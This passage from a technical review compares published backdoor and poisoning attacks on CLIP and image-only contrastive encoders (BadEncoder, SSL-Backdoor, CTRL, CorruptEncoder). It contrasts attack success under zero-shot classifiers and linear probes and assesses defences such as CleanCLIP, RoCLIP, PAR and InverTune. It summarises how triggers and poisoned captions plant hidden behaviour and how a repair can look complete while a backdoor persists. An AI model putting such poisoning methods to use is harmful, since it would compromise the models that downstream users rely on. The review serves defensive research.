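BadEncoder's high score agrees with the tests that Jia and colleagues ran on OpenAI's CLIP. Their attack trains the image encoder to give triggered images features like those of a reference photograph from the target class, while ordinary images keep nearly their old features. The earlier account of these tests gave the results for trained classifiers on the poisoned encoder. The table adds the clean encoder and the zero-shot classifier:

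| Dataset | Trained classifier, clean encoder | Trained classifier, poisoned encoder | Zero-shot, clean encoder | Zero-shot, poisoned encoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 5.37% | 99.33% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| STL10 (10 kinds of object) | 10.00% | 99.81% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| SVHN (10 digits) | 20.79% | 99.99% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The clean encoder's rates differ widely. On SVHN, its zero-shot classifier assigned more than half of the triggered images to the target digit, zero. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was only 11.73%, barely better than guessing among ten digits, so a large part of the apparent attack success rate came from a bad classifier.

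The trained and zero-shot columns come from separate tests of different weights, because Jia and colleagues used different reference photographs for the two kinds of classifier and, on GTSRB and SVHN, different target classes. The attack worked on both readouts, but the small differences between their rates don't show which is more vulnerable.

On STL10, poisoning lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points with the zero-shot classifier (from 94.60% to 92.80%) and by 0.4 points with the trained one. Jia and colleagues explain that the zero-shot classifier is more sensitive because its text embeddings stay fixed, so any shift in the image embeddings can cause errors. A trained classifier learns its weights after the shift and can adjust to it. By the same reasoning, a linear probe may not reveal the attack's damage to the match between images and text.

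The trained classifiers have hidden layers, so they can learn curved boundaries that a linear probe can't. The trigger was also large, a white 50-by-50-pixel square that covers about 5% of a 224-by-224 image and has ten times the area of the patch in BadCLIP's ImageNet probe tests.

### Why the results conflict

When Xiang and colleagues reproduced contrastive poisoning, the backdoor worked equally well on both classifiers. This conflicts with earlier experiments in which the probe resisted similar attacks:

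| | Carlini and Terzis | Liang and colleagues, BadNets | Xiang and colleagues, contrastive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | From scratch | Fine-tuning of OpenAI's CLIP | Fine-tuning of OpenAI's CLIP |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| Share of poisoned pairs | 0.01% | 0.3% | Not given |
| Classifier on frozen features | Linear, 1,000 classes | Linear, 1,000 classes | Type not given, 10 classes |
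| Zero-shot attack success | About 50% | 96.34% | 100.00% |
| Success on frozen features | Lower, no figure given | 0.18% | 100.00% |

The difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning can't explain the conflict by itself, because Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's model and their probe still resisted the attack. The type of image encoder is an unlikely cause too, because the older attacks in the BadCLIP++ study also had almost no effect on an ImageNet probe of a ViT-B/32. The patch doesn't seem to be special either. Bansal and colleagues found that Carlini and Terzis's poisoning method worked equally well with blended, warped and label-consistent triggers, though they didn't test this with probes.

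A higher poisoning rate could shift triggered images far enough to change the probe's prediction. But the probe resisted BadNets even at 0.3%, so the rate can explain Xiang and colleagues' result only if they used a much higher one. They may have, since they list a poisoning ratio of 30% for BadTextTower, but they give no figure for contrastive poisoning.

The number of classes could have a large effect, since the attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than every other class. Suppose each other class has a 0.5% chance of scoring higher than the target, independently of the rest. The attack then succeeds 95.6% of the time with nine other classes (0.995<sup>9</sup>), but only 0.7% of the time with 999 (0.995<sup>999</sup>). Real classes aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly small chances can add up.

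BadEncoder's results fit this pattern. It succeeded more than 99% of the time with 10 and 43 classes, but only 1.38% of the time with the 1,000-class probe in the BadCLIP++ study. However, the 1.38% could also be due to a single unlucky choice of reference photograph. As the three truck photographs showed, BadEncoder fails if the trained classifier mislabels the attacker's reference photograph, and a probe with a clean accuracy of around 64% mislabels about one ImageNet photograph in three.

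Other evidence suggests that the number of classes explains at most part of the difference. In the BadCLIP++ study, BadNets succeeded 23.39% of the time on a ten-class CIFAR-10 probe. That is well above its rate on the ImageNet probe but far below the 100% that Xiang and colleagues reported with the same ten classes.

The remaining difference may come from the data used for contrastive poisoning. Xiang and colleagues don't say which captioned images they used. If they fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-10 itself, with a class sentence as each caption, training would have pulled all aeroplane photographs and all triggered images towards the sentence about aeroplanes. The two groups would then lie close together, and a probe that recognised real aeroplanes would also label triggered images "airplane". In the dog-and-banana example, this would correspond to moving the clean images onto their texts, so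 the probe and the zero-shot classifier would use the same directions.

Over three runs, the contrastively poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 97.83% with the zero-shot classifier and 97.84% with the classifier on frozen features. In OpenAI's own tests, the zero-shot classifier usually scored well below a probe. One would expect such close agreement if fine-tuning had aligned the images of each class with its sentence, but it could also mean that the two columns measure nearly the same thing.

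None of these studies tests the explanation directly. A direct test would require poisoning CLIP once with general web images and once with CIFAR-10, at the same rate and with the same trigger and target, and fitting the same ten-class linear probe to both encoders. A 1,000-class probe on the same two encoders would show how much the number of classes contributes. The effect of training from scratch is just as uncertain, since Carlini and Terzis reported no success rates for their probe.

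## Evidence from contrastive encoders trained on images alone

Contrastive training also works without captions. Each training image is copied twice, with each copy altered, usually by random cropping and colour changes, and the encoder is trained to give the two copies similar embeddings. SimCLR also pushes apart the embeddings of different images in a batch, while MoCo v2 pushes each image's embedding away from a stored queue of earlier embeddings. BYOL and SimSiam use only the matching copies, though researchers usually count them as contrastive.

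Contrastive encoders trained on images alone have no paired text encoder, so they can't be used as zero-shot classifiers. Researchers usually test them by training a classifier on the frozen features and measuring both its clean accuracy and the attack's success. Several of the CLIP studies trained probes but never tested them on triggered images, so the image-only studies are better evidence of how clean accuracy and attack success relate.

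### Ten backdoors with nearly the same accuracy

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, used linear probes to compare clean and poisoned encoders on images with and without a trigger. Their attack, SSL-Backdoor, pastes the trigger, a coloured patch, onto half the training images of one class. In ImageNet-100, that is about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set. The patch appears only with that class, so the encoder learns it as a feature of the class.

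The table gives averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger, with probes trained on 1% of the labels. MSF resembles BYOL. Of the two older methods, Jigsaw learns by reassembling shuffled images and RotNet by predicting how far an image has been rotated.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Triggered images wrongly assigned to target, clean encoder | Triggered images wrongly assigned to target, poisoned encoder |
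|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 60.0% | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 59.0% | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |

The test set has about 4,950 images outside the target class, so BYOL's average of 1,442 errors corresponds to an attack success rate of about 29%. The number of errors varied widely by target class, with 289 (6%) for "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 (74%) for "gas mask". Yet the ten poisoned BYOL encoders all had clean accuracies between 60.6% and 62.5%, higher than the clean encoder's.

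When Saha and colleagues trained the probe on 10% of the labels, the average clean accuracy of the poisoned BYOL encoders rose to 72.7%, but the number of triggered images assigned to the target class also rose, to 1,872. This is probably because the probe had learned more precisely where the target class lies in feature space, and the triggered images were nearby.

Saha and colleagues also measured accuracy on triggered images, as did *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024). This accuracy must also be compared with that of a clean encoder, because a patch can hide part of the object. With the patch, the clean BYOL encoder lost 6.8 points of accuracy and the poisoned ones lost 22.7.

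The attack hardly worked on Jigsaw and RotNet. Saha and colleagues attribute this to neither method pulling two copies of an image together. But both encoders are also poor, and a probe that is right only a fifth of the time may not recognise the target class well enough for a trigger to imitate it.

### One attack, four training methods

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, ran six attacks against SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam to test whether a dataset's owner could plant a backdoor as a watermark and later use it to prove that someone had trained an encoder on the data. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class. Clean accuracy was between 75% and 85% for every combination, while attack success ranged from the chance level of 10% to nearly 100%.

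The training method alone could account for most of that difference. The next table covers CTRL, the attack introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. Its trigger is a faint repeating pattern over the whole image, which survives cropping better than a patch does.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, CTRL encoder | Attack success rate, CTRL |
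|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimCLR | 79.83% | 80.33% | 97.9% |
| SimSiam | 79.83% | 80.37% | 93.2% |
| BYOL | 84.58% | 84.91% | About 66% |
| MoCo v2 | 76.26% | 76.41% | About 10% |

Accuracy rose by about half a point or less in all four rows, including the one where the backdoor failed completely. (The accuracies come from an experiment that trained encoders on 80% of the images, so they may not belong to the same training runs as the success rates.)

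It is unclear whether these figures come from linear probes, because Dai and colleagues don't say how they fitted the classifier behind their "encoder accuracy". They tracked this accuracy throughout training, which would be easiest with a nearest-neighbour classifier, one that gives each image the label of the most similar labelled images. They also report accuracies measured after "fine-tuning" on a labelled fifth of the data, and on CIFAR-10 those also stayed within 1.6 points of the clean encoder's.

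The type of classifier probably doesn't explain the pattern, because *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* found the same order with a small neural network as the classifier. At the same 1% poisoning rate, CTRL succeeded 85.3% of the time on SimCLR, 74.9% on SimSiam and 61.9% on BYOL.

Dai and colleagues found one large loss of accuracy. On ImageNet-100, SSL-Backdoor lowered SimSiam's accuracy from 43.26% to 39.14%, but the attack's success rate stayed near chance. Another attack, Noisy Alignment, succeeded almost every time on the same kind of encoder and left accuracy at 44.46%, so choosing the more accurate encoder would have meant choosing the one with the working backdoor.

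Their measurements are also a reason not to read the backdoor z-score as an attack success rate. On SimCLR, triggered images were more similar to one another than clean images were, by 0.157 for SSL-Backdoor and 0.125 for BLTO, which optimises its trigger. But SSL-Backdoor succeeded at most 39% of the time, compared with 90.8% for BLTO.

### The dispute over CorruptEncoder

Two of the six attacks, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, never did better than chance in the 2026 tests. PoisonedEncoder was an odd choice because it has no trigger that would work on new images. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes a targeted poisoning attack, which makes later classifiers mislabel particular unaltered images that the attacker has chosen.

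Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced CorruptEncoder, an attack that uses a trigger, in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* and reported high success rates. They trained MoCo v2 encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with 0.5% of the images poisoned, then fitted linear probes for four tasks. They summarise an attack by accuracy with a clean encoder, accuracy with the poisoned encoder, and attack success rate. The table also includes the clean encoder's attack success rate, which they measured too.

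| Probe's dataset | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate, clean encoder | Attack success rate, poisoned encoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet100-A (same images as the encoder's training) | 69.3% | 69.6% | 0.4% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet100-B (100 other classes) | 60.8% | 61.2% | 0.4% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 55.8% | 56.9% | 1.5% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 70.8% | 69.7% | 0% | 89.0% |

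Older attacks were tested with the same linear probes. On ImageNet100-A, the encoder poisoned with SSL-Backdoor had a clean accuracy of 70.2% and an attack success rate of 5.5%. For a version of PoisonedEncoder with a trigger patch, the clean accuracy was 70.0% and the attack success rate was 76.7%. The clean accuracies of these two encoders and the one poisoned with CorruptEncoder are within 0.6 points of one another, but their attack success rates range from 5.5% to 96.2%. This is firmer evidence than the CIFAR-10 comparison because the type of classifier is known.

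Dai and colleagues say CorruptEncoder failed because it needs a target class that is absent from the encoder's training data. They think the thousands of clean truck images in CIFAR-10 stopped the encoder from associating the trigger with trucks. This explanation can't be right as stated, because the target in the first row of the table was a dog breed that the encoder's training data did contain, and the success rate there was the highest of the four.

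A weaker version of the explanation may still hold, because the clean images of the target class outnumbered the poisoned ones by much more in CIFAR-10. The two experiments differ in other ways as well:

| | Original experiment | 2026 reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's training images | 100 ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 |
| Share poisoned | 0.5% | 1% |
| Clean target-class images per poisoned image | About 2 | About 10 |
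| Target class | Greater Swiss Mountain Dog | Truck |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 600 |
| Classifier | Linear | Not stated |
| Attack success rate with MoCo v2 | 96.2% | About 10% |

Image size is a likely explanation. CorruptEncoder relies on two random crops of an image, one containing the trigger and the other an object of the target class. The original trigger was 40 pixels wide, wider than a whole CIFAR-10 image, and Zhang and colleagues found that the attack needed a trigger larger than about 20 pixels. The attack also fails if the later classifier mislabels the few example objects the attacker started from, and Dai and colleagues don't say which examples they used.

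Some factors can't explain the different results. Both teams used a ResNet-18 encoder and tried MoCo v2, and the reproduction's higher poisoning rate should have made the attack more effective. The obvious next step was to test CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100, where it had worked before, but Dai and colleagues dropped the attack after the CIFAR-10 result.

### Poisoning that a probe does register

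Availability poisoning aims to make the encoder worse at everything. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) altered every training image by at most 8 steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value, too little to notice. The changes let the encoder match two copies of an image without learning much about what the image shows.

On CIFAR-10, the strongest version of the attack lowered SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 91.8% to 44.9%, MoCo v2's from 91.8% to 55.1% and BYOL's from 92.2% to 56.9%. Random noise of the same size left SimCLR at 90.4%, so the loss comes from the design of the alterations. The damage also carried over to other tasks. A probe trained on clean STL-10 images scored 43.1% on the poisoned SimCLR encoder, compared with 78.2% on the clean one.

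Unlike a backdoor, this attack damages the encoder's features for ordinary images. How far it does so depends heavily on how much of the training data the attacker controls. He and colleagues varied the share for SimCLR and, as a comparison, trained encoders on only the images left unpoisoned:

| Share of images poisoned | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy without the poisoned images |
|---:|---:|---:|
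| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

When 20% or less of the images were poisoned, they lowered probe accuracy by at most 0.6 points more than leaving them out would have. The backdoors described above needed 1% or less. A probe can therefore detect large-scale availability poisoning, such as when a dataset's owner has altered every image to deter unauthorised use, but would probably miss an attacker who controls a few web pages. Even at 50% poisoning, a user with no clean encoder for comparison might consider the accuracy of 83.7% respectable.

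### Back to images and captions

The findings about clean accuracy also apply to vision-language encoders, because the averaging argument holds for any frozen encoder. But the attack success rates can't be assumed to apply, because poisoning CLIP can move the embeddings of triggered images towards the target class's text embedding without bringing them near the embeddings of that class's images.

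An additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the distance between the text and the pictures matters. They trained CLIP from scratch, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions. They poisoned 500 of the pairs, either by Carlini and Terzis's method or by their own. Their version uses half of the poisoned pairs to link pictures of the target class to its name. A linear probe on ImageNet100-B had a clean accuracy of 48.4% with the clean encoder and between 47.7% and 49.0% with the poisoned ones. The attack success rates were:

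| Target class | Clean encoder | Carlini and Terzis's method | CorruptEncoder for CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Street sign | 1.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Komondor | 0.3% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89.0% |

These are success rates against a linear probe for encoders trained from scratch, which Carlini and Terzis plotted without giving the numbers. The results are mixed. The same method on the same data defeated the probe almost completely for two target classes and had no effect for three.

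Zhang and colleagues explain that the training data contained few pairs about Rottweilers, Komondor dogs or lorikeets. The encoder therefore never learned to connect those names with the animals, so pulling an image towards the name did not bring it near real pictures of the animal. Their own attack supplied the missing connection, and the success rate rose from almost nothing to between 57% and 89%. This supports the earlier suggestion that a backdoor reaches the probe when the text and images of the target class lie close together.

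The explanation doesn't cover every case in which an attack failed against a probe. OpenAI's CLIP had almost certainly learned to connect the word "banana" with pictures of bananas, yet the BadNets attack on it succeeded only 0.18% of the time against a probe. That probe had 1,000 classes, compared with 100 here, and the attacker had fine-tuned an already trained model. Zhang and colleagues also give no zero-shot success rates, so it is unknown whether the Rottweiler trigger failed altogether or worked on the zero-shot classifier and failed only on the probe.

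## Probe accuracy in studies of backdoor defences

A study of a backdoor defence has to show that the backdoor is gone and that the encoder is still useful. A linear probe is an obvious test of usefulness, and some defence papers report one, but most of these measure the attack with the zero-shot classifier. A paper can therefore report higher probe accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 0% without testing the probe on triggered images.

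### RoCLIP's two kinds of result

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* introduces RoCLIP, a method for training CLIP on data that may be poisoned. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption in a changing pool instead of its own. A photograph of a dog that contains the trigger and has a caption about bananas will then probably be paired with a caption about something else, which weakens the link between the trigger and bananas. RoCLIP also augments the data by randomly cropping and recolouring the images and swapping words in the captions.

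In the main test, on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP lowered the backdoor success rate from 78% to 0%. Probe accuracy rose on nine of ten datasets, for instance from 70.5% to 79.0% on CIFAR-10. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, and measuring only probe accuracy would have missed this loss.

A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs separates the two ingredients:

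| Training | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Backdoor success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain CLIP | 62.1% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Caption pool only | 60.1% | 36.5% | 0.67% |
| Augmentation only | 72.9% | 48.4% | 0.33% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 67.1% | 39.6% | 0% |

The caption pool nearly eliminated the backdoor while slightly lowering probe accuracy, and augmentation nearly eliminated it while raising probe accuracy by more than 10 points. The RoCLIP team tested 300 triggered images, so 0.33% is a single image. Against this backdoor, then, the full defence beat augmentation by one image and cost 5.8 points of probe accuracy on CIFAR-10. (The pool did more against targeted poisoning, where augmentation alone left a success rate of 12.5% and the full defence left none.)

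The team also trained on poisoned data with the loss from CleanCLIP, a rival defence. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.7%, slightly above RoCLIP's 67.1%, but backdoor success was 49%, the same as for plain CLIP in that comparison. Someone choosing between the two encoders by probe accuracy would have picked the one with the working backdoor. CleanCLIP's inventors designed it for fine-tuning on clean data, so this isn't a fair test of it. Bansal and colleagues had already found that the same combination of losses did little during poisoned training, where the patch trigger still succeeded 90.72% of the time.

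Some of RoCLIP's figures may be unreliable. Another table gives plain CLIP's backdoor success as 37.5%, apparently for the same experiment, but 37.5% of 300 images would be 112.5 images. Plain CLIP and RoCLIP also each have the same probe accuracies, to the decimal, in the experiment with 90 triggered pairs and in the comparison with CleanCLIP's loss, which used 150 pairs. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree that closely on two datasets, so the team probably measured probe accuracy once and reused the results. A probe accuracy and a backdoor success rate in the same row may therefore describe different encoders.

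The paper also does not name the classifier that produced the backdoor success rates. It defines success only as the fraction of images "classified as the adversarial label". The classifier was probably the zero-shot one, because the experiment adapts the protocol of Carlini and Terzis and takes its target label from ImageNet. RoCLIP therefore has no clearly identified test of triggered images under a probe.

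### CleanCLIP, with and without a probe

CleanCLIP starts from an encoder that already has a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, using the sum of CLIP's usual contrastive loss and a self-supervised loss that pulls each image and each caption towards an altered copy of itself. The idea is that a backdoor planted through false captions depends on the association between image and text, which training each encoder separately should weaken.

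The test used a ResNet-50 CLIP model trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions. Of the 3 million training pairs, 1,500 were poisoned, with "banana" as the target class. The table gives the ImageNet results for BadNets, the patch trigger. The last two rows come from a short appendix.

| Treatment of the poisoned model | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Zero-shot | 19.06% | 99.94% |
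| Contrastive loss on clean pairs | Zero-shot | 18.49% | 99.8% |
| Self-supervised loss on clean pairs | Zero-shot | 13.05% | 0.9% |
| Both losses (CleanCLIP) | Zero-shot | 18.10% | 10.46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled images | Fine-tuned classifier | 40.86% | 0% |
| None | Linear probe | About 40% | 89.81% |
| Both losses (CleanCLIP) | Linear probe | About 40% | 3.73% |

Continuing CLIP's ordinary training on clean pairs had almost no effect on the backdoor. The self-supervised loss alone removed it but damaged the match between images and text. Combining the two kept most of the accuracy but removed the backdoor less effectively.

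In the fifth row, training with 50 labelled photographs per class eliminated the backdoor. This result applies only when training changes the encoder.

A probe leaves the encoder unchanged, so a triggered fox has exactly the same embedding after someone fits the probe as before.

The labelled images contain no trigger in either case, so nothing in the training loss directly penalises the backdoor. Fine-tuning removes it as a side effect of changing the encoder's weights. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder may forget much of its earlier training, and one of their results fits this. After fine-tuning on only 5,000 labelled images, clean accuracy was just 12.43%, but the attack success rate was already 0%.

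In the appendix, fine-tuning the encoder and fitting a probe to it both gave a clean accuracy of about 40%, but the attack success rate was 0% with fine-tuning and 89.81% with the probe. Someone who used the same labels both ways would have had no reason to prefer either classifier based on clean accuracy alone.

The last row is the most useful result for someone with a frozen encoder, because it tests a repaired encoder with a new probe. CleanCLIP lowered the attack success rate by 86 points without reducing the probe's accuracy. The remaining success rate of 3.73% is well above chance, which is around 0.06% for a probe of this accuracy, estimated in the same way as for the earlier ImageNet probe. Bansal and colleagues report similar behaviour with other attacks but give no figures.

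### What the undefended probe adds

The backdoor's success rate against the probe was 89.81% before any repair. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on data with the BadNets trigger, the rate against the ImageNet probe was only 0.18%. Both experiments used a ResNet-50, a 1,000-class probe, 1,500 poisoned pairs and the target "banana", so neither the number of classes nor the choice of target is enough to protect a probe.

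The most obvious remaining difference is in training. Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch for 64 passes, so the encoder learned about bananas and the trigger together. Their encoder was also weaker, with a probe accuracy of 40% against about 64% for the fine-tuned one. A weaker encoder probably leaves smaller margins on clean images, so a trigger needs a smaller shift to change the probe's prediction. They also poisoned OpenAI's released model, in much the same way as Liang and colleagues, and CleanCLIP lowered the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%. These figures are zero-shot, though, and probe results for that encoder would have allowed a much closer comparison.

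The result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' explanation for their own mixed findings, which was that caption poisoning affected the probe only if the training data contained enough ordinary pairs about the target. Conceptual Captions has plenty of pairs about bananas. Bansal and colleagues found 1,500 images in it whose real captions mention "banana", which they needed for one of their other attacks.

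A linear probe can confuse triggered images with photographs of real bananas even when the two are far apart. In the poisoned encoder, the banana photographs stayed among the other clean images, with an average cosine similarity to the triggered images of about 0.25 (converted from a distance). The probe's boundaries are flat and the region it assigns to a class has no outer edge, so an image can be far from every real banana and still lie on the banana side of every boundary.

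How far a trigger moves an image's embedding is a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. With the Blended trigger, the average similarity between the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy was about 0.72 after CleanCLIP and 0.65 after supervised fine-tuning. The trigger moved images further after supervised fine-tuning, but its attack success rate was 0%, compared with 9.8% after CleanCLIP.

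### How a repair could miss the probe

CleanCLIP's appendix gives one case in which the zero-shot classifier and the probe improved together, but this need not happen in general. In the earlier dog-and-banana example, one trigger made both classifiers predict "banana", while another changed only the probe's prediction. If a defender's fine-tuning changed the first trigger's effect into the second's, a zero-shot test would indicate a complete repair even though the probe still predicted "banana".

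Fitting a probe can also make a backdoored encoder look repaired. Switching from the zero-shot classifier to the probe on Liang and colleagues' BadNets encoder would have made the backdoor seem to disappear. The encoder would still have responded to the trigger as before, and the same weights could fail again with other labels or in another use. Refitting only the last layer of a poisoned supervised classifier on clean data can have the same effect, because such networks tend to represent triggered images separately from clean ones.

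### PAR

Later defences are more thorough in the range of triggers they cover, but not in the range of classifiers. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Perturb and Recover*, argue that CleanCLIP works best when the trigger resembles one of the alterations it makes to its training images. They tried regular patterns such as stripes and overlaid text, which those alterations don't imitate. Their own defence, PAR, fine-tunes CLIP on 250,000 clean pairs with the loss

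$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}}$$

The second term is the average squared distance between the new embeddings and those of the poisoned model, so subtracting it trains the encoders to move away from their old outputs. Once that distance exceeds 2.15, out of a possible 4, training uses only the ordinary CLIP loss.

These are attack success rates for a ResNet-50 CLIP on ImageNet, all with the zero-shot classifier:

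| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch of random noise (BadNets) | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

Clean accuracy fell from about 57% to about 53% with either defence. PAR lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model without a backdoor by a similar amount, from 59.6% to 54.3%, so most of the loss seems to come from the defence itself and not from removing the backdoor.

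A squared distance of 2.15 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.08, so an image's new embedding is roughly at right angles to its old one. A probe fitted to the old embeddings would be useless, and the user would have to fit a new one. But a large distance doesn't by itself show that the backdoor has gone. If both encoders reversed the sign of every number they produce, the distance would reach its maximum of 4, but the similarity between every image and text would stay the same, with or without the trigger. A new probe could then give the same answers as the old one by reversing its weights.

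Changing only the two final projections could produce such a reversal. OpenAI's probes on vision transformers use the features from before the projection, which would then be unchanged. Singh and colleagues trained all the weights and measured large falls in zero-shot attack success, so PAR clearly changed more than the projections. How much it changed the features that such a probe uses is unknown.

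Singh and colleagues measured attack success with zero-shot classification and with retrieval on COCO, not with a probe. To explain why their attack doesn't simply carry over to larger models that use only CLIP's image encoder, they write that "Without the text encoder, the backdoor is not effective." They don't test this claim, and it can't be true in general, because a linear probe has no text encoder and the BadNets backdoor succeeded against one 89.81% of the time in CleanCLIP's appendix. The claim may hold for some of the models they made by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP, since Liang and colleagues found almost no effect on a probe in that setting. It is least plausible for BadCLIP, because Liang and colleagues had reported a 99.14% success rate for that attack against a probe, and Singh and colleagues took their ResNet-50 BadCLIP model from Liang and colleagues' repository.

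### SafeCLIP

SafeCLIP, a successor to RoCLIP from the same team, sorts the training data into clean and suspect pairs during training. Like RoCLIP, it trains a model from scratch, so it is hard to compare with methods that repair an already trained model. Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning and got a clean accuracy of 39% and an attack success rate of 41%, but they don't consider these results a fair picture of the method.

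They also trained a poisoned model from scratch on SafeCLIP's poisoned images and repaired it with PAR. The attack success rate fell from 91.3% to 0.0%, but the model's zero-shot accuracy was about 6%. With accuracy that low, a probe would have been a better test of whether the encoder was still useful and whether the backdoor was gone. Neither comparison shows how SafeCLIP would affect a probe.

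### InverTune

In *InverTune* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues first try to identify the attacker's target class. They compute a single perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general, then check which class gains the most predictions. In a BadCLIP model with "mushroom" as its target, that class gained 97.23 percentage points. They then search for a pattern that works like the trigger. Finally, they adjust only the neurons that respond strongly to that pattern, so that these neurons react the same way to triggered and clean images.

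The method lowered BadCLIP's zero-shot attack success rate from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. The method depends on finding roughly the right target. When the researchers substituted "bee" for "mushroom", 78.88% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. Related labels worked much better. With "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the attack success rate was 0.97%.

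InverTune's evaluation, like PAR's, uses zero-shot classification and image-to-text retrieval. Its last step gives some reason to expect a benefit for a probe, because it makes the image encoder respond similarly to an image with and without the recovered pattern. However, the earlier steps depend on text, because they use the classifier's text labels to find the target and then look for a pattern that moves images towards the target's text embedding. The first step could therefore miss a backdoor that changed a probe's answers but not the zero-shot classifier's. BadEncoder, which alters the image encoder directly, gave a much weaker signal in that step, with a gain of 4.2 points for "mushroom".

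### How much the settings matter

Published attack success rates after the same defence differ so widely that even a zero-shot result may not carry over to another user's encoder. Three teams tested CleanCLIP against BadCLIP on a ResNet-50, and all kept clean accuracy at about 54%. The attack still succeeded 40.1% of the time for Singh and colleagues, 75.17% for Sun and colleagues, and 89.6% for Liang and colleagues. Results for PAR against BadCLIP on a ViT-B/32 also varied widely. The attack success rate was 18.2% in its inventors' tests and 76.37% in those of Sun and colleagues, who changed PAR's learning rate and used a different target.

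The learning rate alone can have a large effect. In tests of CleanCLIP against the striped patch, Singh and colleagues found that tripling it from 0.00001 to 0.00003 lowered attack success from 89.1% to 16.8%, and clean accuracy from 55.5% to 49.8%. They conclude that the encoder loses the backdoor because its weights move far from their original values, and that CleanCLIP's special loss contributes little. Bansal and colleagues have evidence against this, since the ordinary contrastive loss at the same learning rate left attack success at 99.8% in their tests. The two teams used different triggers and differently trained models, so both may be right about their own setups.

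The repairs also need clean data. After PAR, the attack success rate for the faint stripes was 0.1%, but it was 10.7% when 50 of the 250,000 fine-tuning images carried the trigger.

### Which claims hold for a frozen encoder

| Defence | What it changes | How its inventors measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | Training from scratch | Classifier not named, probably zero-shot |
| CleanCLIP | Both encoders, on clean pairs | Zero-shot, and a linear probe in an appendix |
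| Supervised fine-tuning | Image encoder and a new classifier | The fine-tuned classifier |
| PAR | Both encoders, on clean pairs | Zero-shot and retrieval |
| InverTune | Selected neurons | Zero-shot and retrieval |

Of these defences, only CleanCLIP has a published attack success rate under a linear probe, and that rate was measured with one kind of trigger in a fairly weak encoder. In that case, a surveyor could reasonably expect a new probe on the repaired encoder to be much safer, though not free of the backdoor. CleanCLIP did worse against striped triggers and BadCLIP, which is a reason not to expect a rate of 3.73% elsewhere.

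RoCLIP, PAR and InverTune all change the image encoder, so they may well protect a probe, but their zero-shot results don't establish this. The claim for supervised fine-tuning holds for people who fine-tune, but it doesn't cover those who only fit a probe. Someone fitting a probe could fine-tune the encoder first and then freeze it, so that the probe would at least use the changed features. Bansal and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model only on ImageNet's own classes, so we would still need to test whether fine-tuning protects a probe with other labels.

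The missing measurements would be easy to make because Singh and colleagues have published their code and models, and fitting a probe to a finished encoder takes far less computation than repairing one.

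## How to compare a suspect encoder with a clean one

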